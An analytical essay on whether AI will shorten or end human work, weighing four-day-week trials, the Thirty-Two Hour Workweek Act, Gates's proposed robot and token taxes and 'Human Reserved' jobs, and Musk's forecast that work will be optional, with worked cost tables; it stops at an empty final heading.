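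The largest published trial of a four-day week covered 2,896 employees of 141 companies in Britain, Ireland, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* reports that each company spent about eight weeks reorganising its work, largely by cutting unnecessary meetings and other wasted time. After six months, employees reported less burnout, more job satisfaction, and better mental and physical health than they had two weeks before the change. More than 90% of the companies kept the schedule, and well-being was still high 12 months after the start.

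This is good evidence that employees like a shorter week at full pay, but much weaker evidence that they can produce as much. The researchers, led by the sociologist Wen Fan, didn't analyse company-wide productivity. All the outcomes came from the employees' own reports, and those who wanted to keep the shorter week had a reason to report good results. The companies had also volunteered, so employers who expected to lose output probably didn't take part. The researchers did compare the results with companies that kept a five-day week, but those were all American and included a high proportion of nonprofits and social services, as New Atlas pointed out.

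Hours also fell by less than the term "four-day week" suggests. HealthDay's *Four-Day Work Week Benefits Workers, Employers, Study Says* reports an average reduction of about five hours a week, not eight. Someone who goes from 40 hours to 35 needs to produce 14% more per hour to maintain their output, compared with 25% more for someone who goes to 32. The trial therefore would not have shown that people can do 40 hours' work in 32, even if every company had maintained its output.

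Other trials have similar weaknesses:

- In Britain, 61 companies with about 2,900 employees tried a 20% cut in hours for six months in 2022. Most were still using it a year later, according to Fortune's *Most U.K. companies that took part in the world's largest 4-day workweek* (2024). But only 1,682 people, or 58%, took part in the final survey, by the count in *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of such studies.
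- A trial with more than 900 workers at 33 businesses reported that revenue rose by 8% over six months and was 38% higher than a year earlier, Schawbel writes. Few companies grow by 38% because they gave people a day off. More likely, fast-growing companies were readier to experiment.
- Iceland's trials included about 2,500 public employees, some of them in schools and hospitals, where nobody can save a day by cancelling meetings. Their hours fell only from 40 to 35 or 36.

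Schor's team has since studied a wider set of 245 organisations with 8,700 employees in eight countries, according to Goldberg (2025) in *Book Review*. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Viability of the Four-Day Workweek* says the companies reported steady or better productivity. However, these are again companies that chose the model.

These trials measured how a shorter week affected workers, not whether AI leads to one. To test Huang's forecast, researchers would have to give AI to some companies and not to others, and see whether hours fell. Some employers do credit AI with saving them enough time to start or keep a four-day week, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Slashdot. But the London company Earthly adopted its four-day week before it had ChatGPT. It had worked that schedule for over two years when Prakash (2023) described how ChatGPT made it easier to keep.

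### Choosing a shorter week by law

Sanders wants Congress to shorten the workweek by law rather than leave the decision to employers. On 8 September 2026 he and Representative Mark Takano announced they were reintroducing the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act, which Takano first introduced in 2021. Sanders presented it as a way for working families to share in the gains from AI. Major unions support it, but Congress did not pass earlier versions.

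The 2024 version of the U.S. Senate's *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act* would lower the overtime threshold from 40 hours a week to 32. The threshold would drop to 38 hours at least 180 days after enactment, then by two hours a year until it reached 32. People could still work five days, but employers would owe time and a half above the threshold or after eight hours in a day, and double pay after 12 hours in a day. The daily rule would make it expensive to fit 40 hours into four ten-hour days. Employers also could not cut a worker's weekly pay or benefits because of the change.

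Under these rules, the firm with 100 workers could decide against dismissing 20 of them, which was previously its cheapest option. If the $1,200 weekly wage now covers 32 hours, the hourly rate is $37.50 and each overtime hour costs $56.25, so a 40-hour week costs $1,650 in wages per worker. Including insurance, keeping 80 people at 40 hours would cost the firm $148,000 a week, while keeping all 100 at 32 hours would cost $140,000.

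But the AI would no longer reduce the firm's labour costs, so the firm would have less reason to buy it. It might look instead for software that replaces whole jobs, since each hour of labour now costs 25% more. The 2024 text also protects the pay of workers whom the change brings under the new threshold, but it doesn't seem to stop a firm from offering later recruits $960 for the same 32 hours.

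The bill would also cut hours faster than productivity is growing. Sataua reports that the 2026 bill would reach 32 hours after about four years. To produce as much in 32 hours as in 40 by then, workers would have to raise their output per hour by 25%, or 5.7% a year. At 2.1% a year, it would rise by less than 9%, and labour costs per unit of output would go up by about 15% for workers who moved from 40 hours to 32 at full pay. Offices could make up some of the difference by cutting pointless meetings, as companies in the trials apparently did. A care home needs staff there every day, so it would have to hire more people, which would create jobs but also raise its prices.

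The bill also covers only employees entitled to overtime. Many managers, professionals and software engineers are exempt, and AI is changing their work fastest.

Gates also treats the shorter week as something to choose. In his annual letter (reproduced in Pringle, *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full*, 9 January 2026), he wrote that AI will produce far more with less labour and that "we could reduce the work week". Society might also decide to keep AI out of some areas. He thinks it should be possible "in a mathematical sense" to share the gains so that everyone benefits. The table for the firm supports the mathematics, since 100 people at 32 hours produce as much as before. But Gates proposes no law or tax in the letter to make employers choose that option. He says only that society should use 2026 to prepare, including by working out which policies would best spread the wealth.

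OpenAI made a more specific proposal in April 2026. NDTV reports that the company wants governments to encourage employers and unions to pilot a 32-hour week at full pay, provided that output and service stay constant. If a pilot succeeded, the shorter week would become permanent or workers would get paid leave that they could save up. The pilots would measure output, which Fan's team did not. If only some of the employers introduced new AI tools, the pilots could also provide the missing test of whether AI makes the shorter week possible.

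## Gates's claim that humans will not be needed for most things

Bill Gates had raised the idea of a shorter work week in February 2025 on *The Tonight Show*, where he also made his best-known prediction about AI. He wondered whether people should "just work like 2 or 3 days a week", according to Laptop Mag, and said he understood why some found the future frightening. IFLScience reported that when Jimmy Fallon then asked whether the world would still need humans, Gates replied, "Not for most things."

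Gates expected people to keep a few activities for themselves, such as baseball, because nobody wants to watch computers play it. But he said "making things and moving things and growing food" would "over time" become "basically solved problems", though he gave no date. These examples cover less of the economy than they seem to, since manufacturing, transport, warehousing and farming employ roughly 21 million Americans, about 13% of all workers. Far more people work in shops, offices, hospitals, schools and restaurants.

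### What "not needed" can mean

The phrase could mean that AI can do the work, that AI does it more cheaply than people, or that nobody has a job doing it any more. These can happen decades apart. Manufacturers sold push-button lifts from around 1900, but passengers distrusted them, and many buildings kept an operator until the 1950s or later. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), the economist James Bessen looked at 270 occupations listed in the 1950 US census and found that automation had since eliminated only one, the lift operator, although machines had taken over a great many tasks and some of the other occupations had shrunk badly.

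People still do some work that machines do better. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but professional players still earn a living because spectators prefer to watch people. Gates's baseball example is similar, but spectators can't support many jobs.

Gates's remarks to Fallon best fit the claim about what AI will be able to do, since a "solved problem" is one that machines can handle. Viewers worried about their jobs would naturally have taken them as a claim about employment. That is a much stronger claim, and it doesn't follow even if AI becomes better than people at everything.

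### Work for people when AI is better at everything

Suppose that in an hour, an AI running on one server can produce ten engineering designs or teach 20 lessons, while a person can produce one design or teach ten lessons. The AI is ten times as fast at design and twice as fast at teaching, so there seems to be no reason to employ the person for either.

But computing power may be scarce. Suppose the economy has 1,000 servers and 1,000 workers, and the public wants 10,000 lessons every hour.

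| Who teaches | Lessons | Designs by AI | Designs by people | Total designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, on 500 of the servers | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

If people teach, the economy gets 4,000 more designs and the same number of lessons. In the time it takes to teach a lesson, a server could produce half a design, while a person could produce only a tenth of one. People therefore have a comparative advantage in teaching, even though the AI is better at it.

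Everyone in this economy can therefore have a job, but their pay depends on the price of computing. If a design sells for $10, a server earns $100 an hour designing. Its owner will switch it to teaching only if the 20 lessons it can teach in an hour bring in at least $100, or $5 each. A person who teaches ten lessons an hour can therefore charge up to $50 an hour. If she asks for more, the school will rent half an hour of server time instead.

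As companies build more servers, the price of server time falls, and her maximum wage falls with it:

| Price of an hour of server time | Highest price of a lesson | Most a teacher can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $5 | $50 |
| $40 | $2 | $20 |
| $14.50 | $0.73 | $7.25 |
| $4 | $0.20 | $2 |

People keep their comparative advantage in every row. But the US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, so once server time costs less than $14.50 an hour, no school can legally hire a teacher at a wage that competes with the AI. She would be unemployed, whereas without a minimum wage she would have a job at terrible pay. Low wages would buy more lessons and designs than they do today, because AI would make those cheap, but AI can't make more land to build houses on.

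Pascual Restrepo reached a similar result in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), which models an economy where AI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes essential work, which limits growth if too little of it is done, from non-essential work. Producing energy is an example of the first and hospitality of the second. In the model, computers eventually take over all essential work, while people may keep some of the rest. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

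In the server example, 1,000 people do work worth the output of 500 servers. With 1,000 servers in the economy, the people earn a third of all income. With a million servers, they earn 0.05%, even if the teacher still gets $50 an hour. If everyone then stopped working, the economy would barely shrink, which is the reason for Restrepo's title.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modeled what happens to wages as machines take over simple tasks first and then more complex ones. Automation crowds workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages, while investment in machines and buildings raises wages by making those tasks more valuable. Wages may rise forever if there is always more complex work that machines can't yet do, but they collapse if human work has a maximum complexity and AI reaches it. They can also fall earlier if automation outpaces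 investment.

### What AI and robots can do in late 2026

AI can already do a good deal of skilled office work, though not reliably. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported on the research tasks that its staff give to AI agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so the agents would probably do worse on a random sample of research work.

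AI can be cheaper than a person even if it sometimes fails, depending on how much a failure costs. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours at $100 an hour. An AI attempt costs $40, and she needs half an hour to check the result. If the AI has failed, she does the whole task herself.

| AI's success rate | Average cost per task | Researcher's time per task |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $300 | 3 hours |
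| 23% | $321 | 2.8 hours |
| 46% | $252 | 2.1 hours |
| 79% | $153 | 1.1 hours |

With these invented costs, AI is worth using only if it succeeds more than 30% of the time. If its success rate doubles from 23% to 46%, it goes from wasting money to saving 16%. This is one reason employers might show little interest in AI for years and then adopt it quickly.

The total cost of AI can also be high. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but it pays for both the AI and the researcher, so it must think they produce more together.

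Robots are further behind, as Gates concedes in *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged version of an essay he published in August 2026. But he thinks Americans underestimate how fast dexterous robots are advancing, because much of the work is happening in China. *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* (Hutchinson, 2026) includes a picture of a humanoid chef exhibited at a Beijing robot conference that August. A trade-fair display is weak evidence that a robot could work a dinner shift in a crowded kitchen.

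Huang has been inconsistent about robots. In early 2025 he said the technology for humanoid robots was "just around the corner", Laptop Mag reported. That September he said building data centres would take hundreds of thousands of electricians, plumbers and carpenters, according to Fore. Builders wouldn't need so many people for long if capable robots were that close.

Gates worries about people on $20 an hour losing their jobs to robots that cost $10 an hour. A robot's hourly cost depends partly on how many hours it works. Suppose one costs $100,000, lasts five years and needs $20,000 a year for repairs and electricity, for a total of $40,000 a year. Working a single shift, or 2,000 hours a year, it would cost $20 an hour and save nothing on wages, but a second shift would cut that to $10. Hotels run day and night and most building sites don't, so the same robot could replace a hotel cleaner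 well before it replaced a builder's labourer.

### The essay of August 2026

Gates used to be fairly relaxed about jobs. In August 2025 he said that rising productivity could give people smaller school classes or longer holidays, "so it's not a bad thing" (Fortune, 2025). In his January 2026 letter, he expected the effect on jobs to grow over the next five years (Pringle, 2026). On 26 August 2026 he published a nearly 6,000-word essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026), under the headline "The turbulent AI era is here".

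Gates told The New York Times that recent progress in AI had far surpassed his expectations. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), which carried the interview, reports that technology had stunned him three times: in 1980, when he saw a graphical user interface; in 2022, when OpenAI showed him what became ChatGPT; and in 2026, when he looked closely at Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. He judged such tools "in a meaningful sense better than I am" at coding, the subject he knows best.

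Gates argues in the essay that many jobs will disappear for good. He distinguishes AI from the American shift from farms to offices, which optimists often cite because it didn't cause lasting mass unemployment. That shift, he says, took several generations and created jobs that needed human thought, while AI can replace human thought. Farm employment did fall slowly, from about 40% of American workers in 1900 to about 2% in 2000, or roughly 0.4 percentage points a year. Many farmers could work until they retired while their children found other jobs. If AI eliminated a fifth of all jobs in ten years, the change would be five times as fast, and workers in mid-career would have to change occupations.

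Gates expects desk jobs to go first. He lists sales, customer support, software engineering and paralegal work, then tasks that still need trained staff, such as assessing loan applications and deciding which patients need care most urgently. He thinks robots will "begin to compete with people on some physical tasks" in construction and hospitality by the end of the decade. The new jobs will mostly require skills that take years to learn, so they will be little help to people who need income soon.

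Some reports made the essay sound more certain than it is. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, wrote that software engineering would be among the first jobs to disappear. Gates wrote only that it may be among the first affected, and he expects smaller net losses there because cheaper software will create new demand. Hutchinson wrote that Gates predicts massive unemployment. Gates does mention the unemployment of the Great Depression, but he adds that AI "may not reach this level". He argues that, unlike the job losses of the Depression, those caused by AI would not end when the economy recovered.

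He also complains that "there is no plan to ease the entry into the AI era". He would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, but doesn't expect one, because companies and governments have too much to gain from going faster.

### Closer to Hinton, further from Huang

Gates now gives the same main reason for job losses as Hinton. He told The New York Times that mass job losses were inevitable if nobody addressed them, because AI would spread through the whole economy and leave little room for one industry to take in workers from another. Hinton's example is a call-centre worker who finds that AI can do her next job too. Ten days earlier, Fortune had reissued its story that paired the two men on much thinner evidence.

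They still differ about the scale. Hinton spoke of "massive unemployment" at Georgetown, while Gates hedges about whether unemployment will reach Depression levels and says the damage to white-collar jobs has so far been modest. But in Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), Gates staked his reputation on the claim that AI "will be very bad for the job market". By November, Hinton was describing mass unemployment as one possible result of failing to manage AI, so Gates had arguably become the more definite. Neither has given an unemployment rate against which his prediction could be checked.

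Huang answered Gates on Fox Business the same week: "I love the heck out of Bill, but I don't see what he sees." *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Huang expects AI to be "a net job creator at a scale that we have never seen", although he also expects it to disrupt many jobs and thinks society should support the people affected. He said that when companies become more productive, they hire people rather than lay them off, because they want to grow.

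That is often true of a single company but not of its industry. A courier firm with better software can cut its prices, win customers from a rival and hire 20 drivers while the rival dismisses 30. Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo found this pattern among French manufacturers in *Competing with Robots* (2020). Firms that bought robots hired more people, but their competitors lost so many jobs that the overall effect on employment was negative. Huang also appealed to history, but that doesn't answer Gates, who argues that AI differs from earlier technology because it can replace human thought.

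Gates also has financial ties to the industry, which he disclosed, and the profits go to his foundation, according to CTV News. His main proposal, a tax on AI, would tend to reduce those profits, so it goes against his financial interest. Huang opposes such a tax, which is consistent with his own financial interest.

*Smith’s Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates’ AI Job‑Loss Warnings* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Smith School, presents another objection to Gates. Gupta, a professor at the school, thinks the data on hiring and entry-level jobs show no disruption so far, and would prefer a four-day week if displacement grows. Current data are relevant to Gates's claim that the damage has begun, but they can't refute a forecast about the end of the decade.

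### Taxes on robots and AI

Windows Central's *Bill Gates says robots that take your job should pay taxes too* recalls that Gates proposed a robot tax in 2017, when he told Quartz that the government taxes the income of someone who does $50,000 worth of factory work. The 2026 essay extends the idea to AI tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage. Gates argues that employers pay payroll tax on wages but can usually deduct the cost of a robot from their taxable profit right away, so the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines".

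The deduction matters less than this suggests, because employers can deduct wages right away too. The clearer difference is payroll tax, which costs an American employer 7.65% of most wages. A $20-an-hour worker costs the employer $21.53, so a robot is cheaper if it costs less than that. If the government also charged 7.65% on robots, they would be cheaper only below $20. The tax would protect a job only where the robot costs between $20 and $21.53 an hour. To protect the worker from Gates's $10 robot, the tax would have to be about 115%. Gates claims only that a tax would slow the change "a little".

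A robot tax could help replace lost tax revenue. When an unmarried worker earning $50,000 a year loses her job, the government loses about $7,650 in payroll taxes, counting her share and her employer's, and $3,800 in federal income tax. If a $25,000 robot replaces her, her employer's profit rises by almost $29,000, and the 21% corporate tax on that recovers about $6,000. The government is still short about $5,400, before she claims any benefits.

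Economists attacked Gates's proposed robot tax in 2017. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, quotes the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, who called it "protectionism against progress". Robert Seamans of New York University warned that where robots help workers rather than replace them, the tax would reduce hiring and wage growth. Gates accepts that the tax is inefficient, but argues that critics overlook the wider value of work and that a society made richer by AI can afford some inefficiency. His argument is reasonable if AI does make society much richer, but it also means that the tax makes more sense later than now.

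Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, supports the robot tax but not the token tax. In GeekWire, he compared the token tax to taxing keystrokes, because tokens measure how much work an AI does, not how many people it displaces. He argued that a class learning calculus with an AI tutor uses tokens continuously, while an AI that replaces a 40-person customer service centre might use relatively few.

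Etzioni's comparison may be wrong about the quantities. If the centre takes 2,400 calls a day and each uses 5,000 tokens, it uses 12 million tokens a day, compared with 1.5 million for 30 students using 50,000 each. But this strengthens his broader point. A tax of $1 per million tokens would raise $12 a day from the centre, or 30 cents for each lost job. The payroll tax on a $20-an-hour employee is about $12 a day. To match that, the token tax would have to be about $41 per million, and each student would pay about $2 a day in tax to learn calculus.

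Falling prices make a fixed tax per token hard to maintain. Etzioni notes that the price of a million tokens from an AI as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. A tax of $1 per million tokens would have been 5% of the 2022 price and 14 times the 2024 price. A percentage tax avoids this problem, and its revenue could still grow if total spending on AI rises. Etzioni also objects that people can run AI on their own computers or buy it from China, and a percentage tax doesn't solve that.

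Gates wants any tax to spare beneficial uses such as medicine and education, but AI that makes medicine cheaper may do so by replacing medical staff. Officials would often have to both tax and exempt the same software. Congress may have to decide how to treat such software, since Representative Greg Casar proposed a token tax bill in August, according to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*.

Governments could tax the owners of AI without having to count tokens or define a robot. In November Gates told the Financial Times that tax systems would have to change, "including the ability to tax people with huge wealth". Pringle (2026) adds in *Bill Gates believes a billionaire's tax is the only option* that the richest 1% of Americans own more than half of the US stock market. Huang is also "perfectly fine" with proposals to tax the ultra-wealthy more. But a wealth tax wouldn't make robots more expensive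 than workers, so it could pay for a safety net without doing much to save jobs.

### Jobs reserved for people

Gates proposes that society make some work "Human Reserved", keeping it for people even when machines could do it. He compares this to a nature reserve, where people could build roads but choose not to. Society would reserve some work permanently because it is so personal. A robot could tell a patient that she has an incurable disease, he writes, "yet it shouldn't". Other jobs would be protected temporarily because the people in them would struggle to change careers. His example is a 55-year-old construction worker who would not find work in an elder care facility fulfilling. In education and mental health care, people would stay in charge and use AI to do more.

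Gates told Axios that he could imagine reserving at most 40% of jobs for humans at first, in "a very extreme form" of the idea. In the United States, that would protect about 64 million of 160 million jobs and leave 96 million open to machines. Sanders's staff expect almost exactly that many jobs to disappear, but the match is a coincidence, and unprotected jobs would not necessarily be lost.

Even the 40% may involve less than 40% of today's working hours. Gates told GeekWire that he had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to explore ways of reaching that figure, including shorter workdays and earlier retirement. If people worked six hours a day instead of eight, filling 40% of today's jobs would take 30% of today's working hours.

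Foreign competition limits which jobs a country can reserve for humans. A law could keep robots off American building sites, because the work has to be done there. It could do little to protect jobs at a call centre or software company whose foreign rivals use AI and sell to the same customers. Reserving jobs therefore works better for local, physical work, which Gates expects AI to reach last, than for the desk jobs he expects to go first.

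Etzioni accepts reserving for people the moments when a human presence is the point, but not protecting jobs because workers have nowhere else to go. He would rather spend revenue from fairer taxes on retraining and topping up the pay of people who move to lower-paid work. Suppose the construction worker earns $40,000 a year and a robot could do his job for $20,000. If he moves to a care job at $34,900, which Etzioni gives as the median for home health and personal care aides, a top-up of $5,100 keeps his income the same. The building work and the top-up together cost $25,100 instead of $40,000, and someone who needs care gets an aide. Gates's objection is that the man may hate care work, and the top-up doesn't address that.

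The permanent form of the proposal also has a weakness when applied to care. Gates got the idea partly from watching the people who looked after his father through Alzheimer's disease. Etzioni points out that the government projects about 765,000 openings a year for such aides through 2034, and that low pay makes them hard to fill. Without enough carers, a rule that only people may provide care would reserve it for families who can pay the most. Etzioni would let machines cover the hours when no aide is available. He has an interest in that conclusion because he sits on the board of a company that makes an AI companion for old people, but the shortage is real.

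## Musk's claim that work will be optional

Gates wants to reserve some jobs for people even when machines could do them. Musk expects that nobody will need a job, because AI and robots will supply whatever people want. He made this prediction at least three times in late 2025:

| Date | Occasion | Musk's words | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Post on X | "AI and robots will replace all jobs. Working will be optional" | None given |
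| 19 November 2025 | US-Saudi Investment Forum | "My prediction is that work will be optional" | "maybe it's 10, 20 years or something like that" |
| 30 November 2025 | *People by WTF* podcast | "Working at all will be optional" | "less than 20 years", perhaps 10 or 15 |

Musk wrote the October post in response to news that Amazon planned to automate 75% of its operations, according to TASS's *Musk says AI, robots will replace humans, making work optional*. Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades* quotes the forum speech, in which he added that it would take "a lot of work to get to that point". In the post, the speech and the November 2025 podcast, he compared having a job to growing vegetables, which is harder than buying them but which some people enjoy. NDTV's *Working Will Be Optional In Next 20 Years* reports that he also said in the podcast that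 work would be "like a hobby, pretty much", and that people could "play this back in 20 years" if he turned out to be wrong.

Musk says a "universal high income" will replace wages. He used the phrase with Rishi Sunak in 2023 to distinguish it from a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that covers only the essentials (Hilotin, *Elon Musk*). "If you can think of it, you can have it," he said on a podcast (Coacci, 2025, *Forget the four-day workweek, Elon Musk predicts you won’t have to work*). In January 2026 he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that saving for retirement would not matter (*Fortune*).

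Musk made his most specific statement in April 2026, when he called federal cheques "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI" in a post reproduced in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026). So Musk, like Hinton, expects AI to cause unemployment, but he thinks the government can make it harmless.

Musk sounded more like Huang at the White House on 29 September. He predicted an "age of abundance" with better medical care for everyone, and a reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk replied that "jobs have always changed", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, and gave the example of the clerks who once calculated bank interest by hand. But those clerks could find other work, which would be impossible if AI and robots replaced all jobs.

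### When work is optional

Work is already optional for many pensioners and for the rich, who can live acceptably without wages and count on continuing to do so. Musk claims it will be optional for nearly everyone, including people who own no shares or land.

Suppose two employers each cut one bookkeeping job because of AI. One bookkeeper has no other income and looks for work, so she is unemployed. The other receives $40,000 a year from a public fund and takes up painting, so she doesn't need a job.

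In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 600 have jobs and 25 are looking for one. Suppose AI eliminates 540 of the jobs. If everyone who loses a job needs wages and looks for work, 565 of the 625 people in the labour force are unemployed, or 90%. If all 565 can live well on other income and stop looking, the unemployment rate is zero and labour-force participation falls to 6%. Hinton and Musk could therefore predict the same fall in employment but disagree about whether people without jobs would live well.

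Low labor force participation wouldn't be enough to prove Musk right, because people can also leave the workforce out of despair. To test his claim fairly in 2045, researchers would have to find out what people without jobs live on.

The word "optional" also describes leaving a job better than keeping one. A gardener can grow tomatoes for pleasure, but she can't make a living from them if the supermarket sells better ones for a tenth of what hers cost to grow. If AI does accounts almost for free, an accountant who loves the work can carry on, but probably without clients.

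Musk's prediction depends on four things:

1. AI and robots can do nearly all work.
2. They produce enough for everyone to live well.
3. Everyone receives a large enough share of it.
4. People accept a life in which nobody needs them to work.

### Musk's record on automation

Robots are the main technical obstacle to making work optional. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Rogelberg (2025) that she also expects full automation eventually but doubts Musk's timetable. Robots are still expensive and specialised, and engineers have been improving machines for two centuries, so she expects further progress to get harder. AI software has become cheaper much faster than robots have.

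Tesla has no revenue yet from Optimus, its humanoid robot. At the company's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said a useful version made at scale should arrive around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Tesla has started production on a line in Fremont, California, where it aims to make a million robots a year. 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reports that Musk expects the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027, mainly for dangerous or repetitive industrial work.

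Phillips (2026) reports in *Musk Said Robots Will Outproduce All Humans, Then Promised Austin 30,000 Jobs* that Musk has also promised that a billion humanoid robots will produce more than all of humanity within a decade. If manufacturers made a million robots in the first year, they would have to double production every year to reach a billion in ten years. They would make 512 million in the tenth year alone, compared with the roughly 90 million vehicles the world's car industry makes a year.

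His earlier forecasts about automation give reason to doubt the dates:

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
| Robots do nearly all the work of building the Model 3 car | About 2018 | Tesla removed some of the robots, and Musk wrote that "humans are underrated" |
| More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla began rides with nobody supervising in the car in January 2026 |
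| Tesla robotaxis available to half of Americans | End of 2025 | Tesla offered rides in Austin and the San Francisco area |
| Humanoid robots in high production for other companies | "Hopefully" 2026 | Musk now expects the first deliveries around the end of 2027 |

Musk has met some deadlines. In August 2021 he said Tesla would probably have a prototype humanoid the following year, and it showed one in September 2022. Other things he promised have arrived late. By December 2026 Tesla's robotaxis operated in eight cities in Texas and Florida and had driven 10 million miles without a driver, according to 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Tesla had more than 1,000 of its purpose-built Cybercabs in Texas, about a thousandth of the fleet Musk had predicted for 2020.

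Musk's record shows that he is too optimistic about machines in the physical world, but it is hard to say how much to adjust the 2045 date for this. Driverless rides began about five years after the deadline, and adding five years to 2045 gives 2050. But they also took about four times as long as Musk said they would, and multiplying 20 years by four gives 2105.

Musk also has a large financial interest in people believing him. He told the meeting that Optimus could eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue, and one of the targets in his trillion-dollar pay package is to deliver a million robots. Buyers and investors have more reason to welcome those robots if they expect a universal high income than if they expect mass unemployment.

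### What would stay scarce

Even if robots could do all the work, some things would remain scarce. Musk told the forum that there would still be limits on "power, electricity and mass". Penthouses would also be limited, because each tower has only one top floor, however many towers robots build. After Musk's April post, users asked how everyone could afford a penthouse, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*.

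Musk expects that people won't have to live in a city for a job, so location might matter less. The many people who pay high rents mainly to be near an employer could move somewhere cheaper. Others would still compete for homes near the sea, their friends or good schools.

Musk also claims that money will disappear. He argued in the podcast that people would no longer need it "as a database for labor allocation", according to Fortune (2025). But people also use money to decide who gets a beach house and which factory gets electricity, so a society without it would need another method, such as a lottery, a queue or an official's decision. Work could still become optional, since people can live well without luxuries such as beach houses.

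### Why abundance might not reach everyone

Suppose robots do all the work in the hypothetical town and raise its yearly income from $50 million to $500 million. Fifty residents own all the robots and land, and the other 950 have no wages or property. Paying all 1,000 adults $50,000 a year would cost $50 million, or a tenth of the town's income. The town could easily afford to make work optional, but the owners could also keep everything. They wouldn't need the other residents as workers, or even as customers if the owners produced goods for one another.

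Whether abundance reaches everyone therefore depends on political decisions, not just on how many robots are built. Gizmodo made the same point in 2025, writing that free income would require a political change rather than a technological one.

Stanciuc notes that Americans spent $14,775 each on healthcare in 2024, nearly twice the average of comparable rich countries, yet 26.7 million people were uninsured throughout 2025. Robot surgeons could make treatment much cheaper, but somebody would still have to decide that people without money can have it.

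Automation could also make sharing the gains harder. Workers can strike for a larger share as long as employers need them, but they lose that power once robots can replace them. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Despite his new trillionaire status* that Marinescu worries the people who gain from AI will ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems. Musk became the first trillionaire that month, when SpaceX went public.

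On the other hand, people without jobs can still vote. If most voters lost their wages, most would gain from a universal payment, and politicians would have a strong reason to offer one. Governments can also act quickly in an emergency. Congress approved payments of $1,200 to most American adults in March 2020, and the first arrived within weeks.

Musk has not said who should pay, and he hasn't consistently supported free income. In August 2026 he suggested that free bread had been one of ancient Rome's problems. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk*, found this odd coming from a man who promises that nobody will have to work. Musk could reply that Rome still needed its people to work and a robot economy won't. But that wouldn't explain what people should live on while robots have taken only some jobs.

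### What an income for every adult would cost

The United States has about 270 million adults and produces about $32 trillion of goods and services a year. Paying every adult $25,000 would cost $6.75 trillion, or 21% of that output.

In the table, a payment counts as easy to fund if it costs no more than 10% of output, about twice what Social Security costs now. That limit is a matter of judgement. The table leaves out inflation and keeps the number of adults constant.

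| Yearly payment per adult | Total cost | Share of current output | Output at which it would cost 10% | Yearly growth needed to get there by late 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000, about the poverty line for one person | $4.3 trillion | 13.5% | $43 trillion | 1.6% |
| $25,000 | $6.75 trillion | 21% | $68 trillion | 4.0% |
| $50,000 | $13.5 trillion | 42% | $135 trillion | 7.9% |
| $100,000 | $27 trillion | 84% | $270 trillion | 11.9% |

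US output has grown by about 2% a year since 2000. At that rate, the US could easily fund a payment at the poverty line by 2045, even if AI did not speed up growth. A payment of $50,000, which more people would call a high income, would require growth about four times as fast for 19 years. China sustained growth that fast for decades, but it started poor and could copy technology from richer countries.

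These are gross costs. If a well-paid engineer receives $25,000 and pays $25,000 more in tax, the payment costs nobody else anything. The net cost is therefore much lower while most people still earn wages, but it approaches the gross cost as wages disappear.

Americans could already afford the smallest payment. US taxes at all levels of government take about 26% of output, and adding the full 13.5% would bring them to about 39%, less than in France. Voters have chosen not to do this, partly because they worry that people would stop working. That worry would matter much less if robots did the work, but people would still object to paying the tax.

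Musk promises abundance to the whole world, which would be much harder to deliver. Paying each of the world's roughly 5.8 billion adults $25,000 a year would cost $145 trillion annually, more than the world currently produces. A smaller payment would be enough in poor countries, where living costs are lower, but a country with no robot makers to tax would depend on the generosity of other countries.

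### Taxes, public ownership and falling prices

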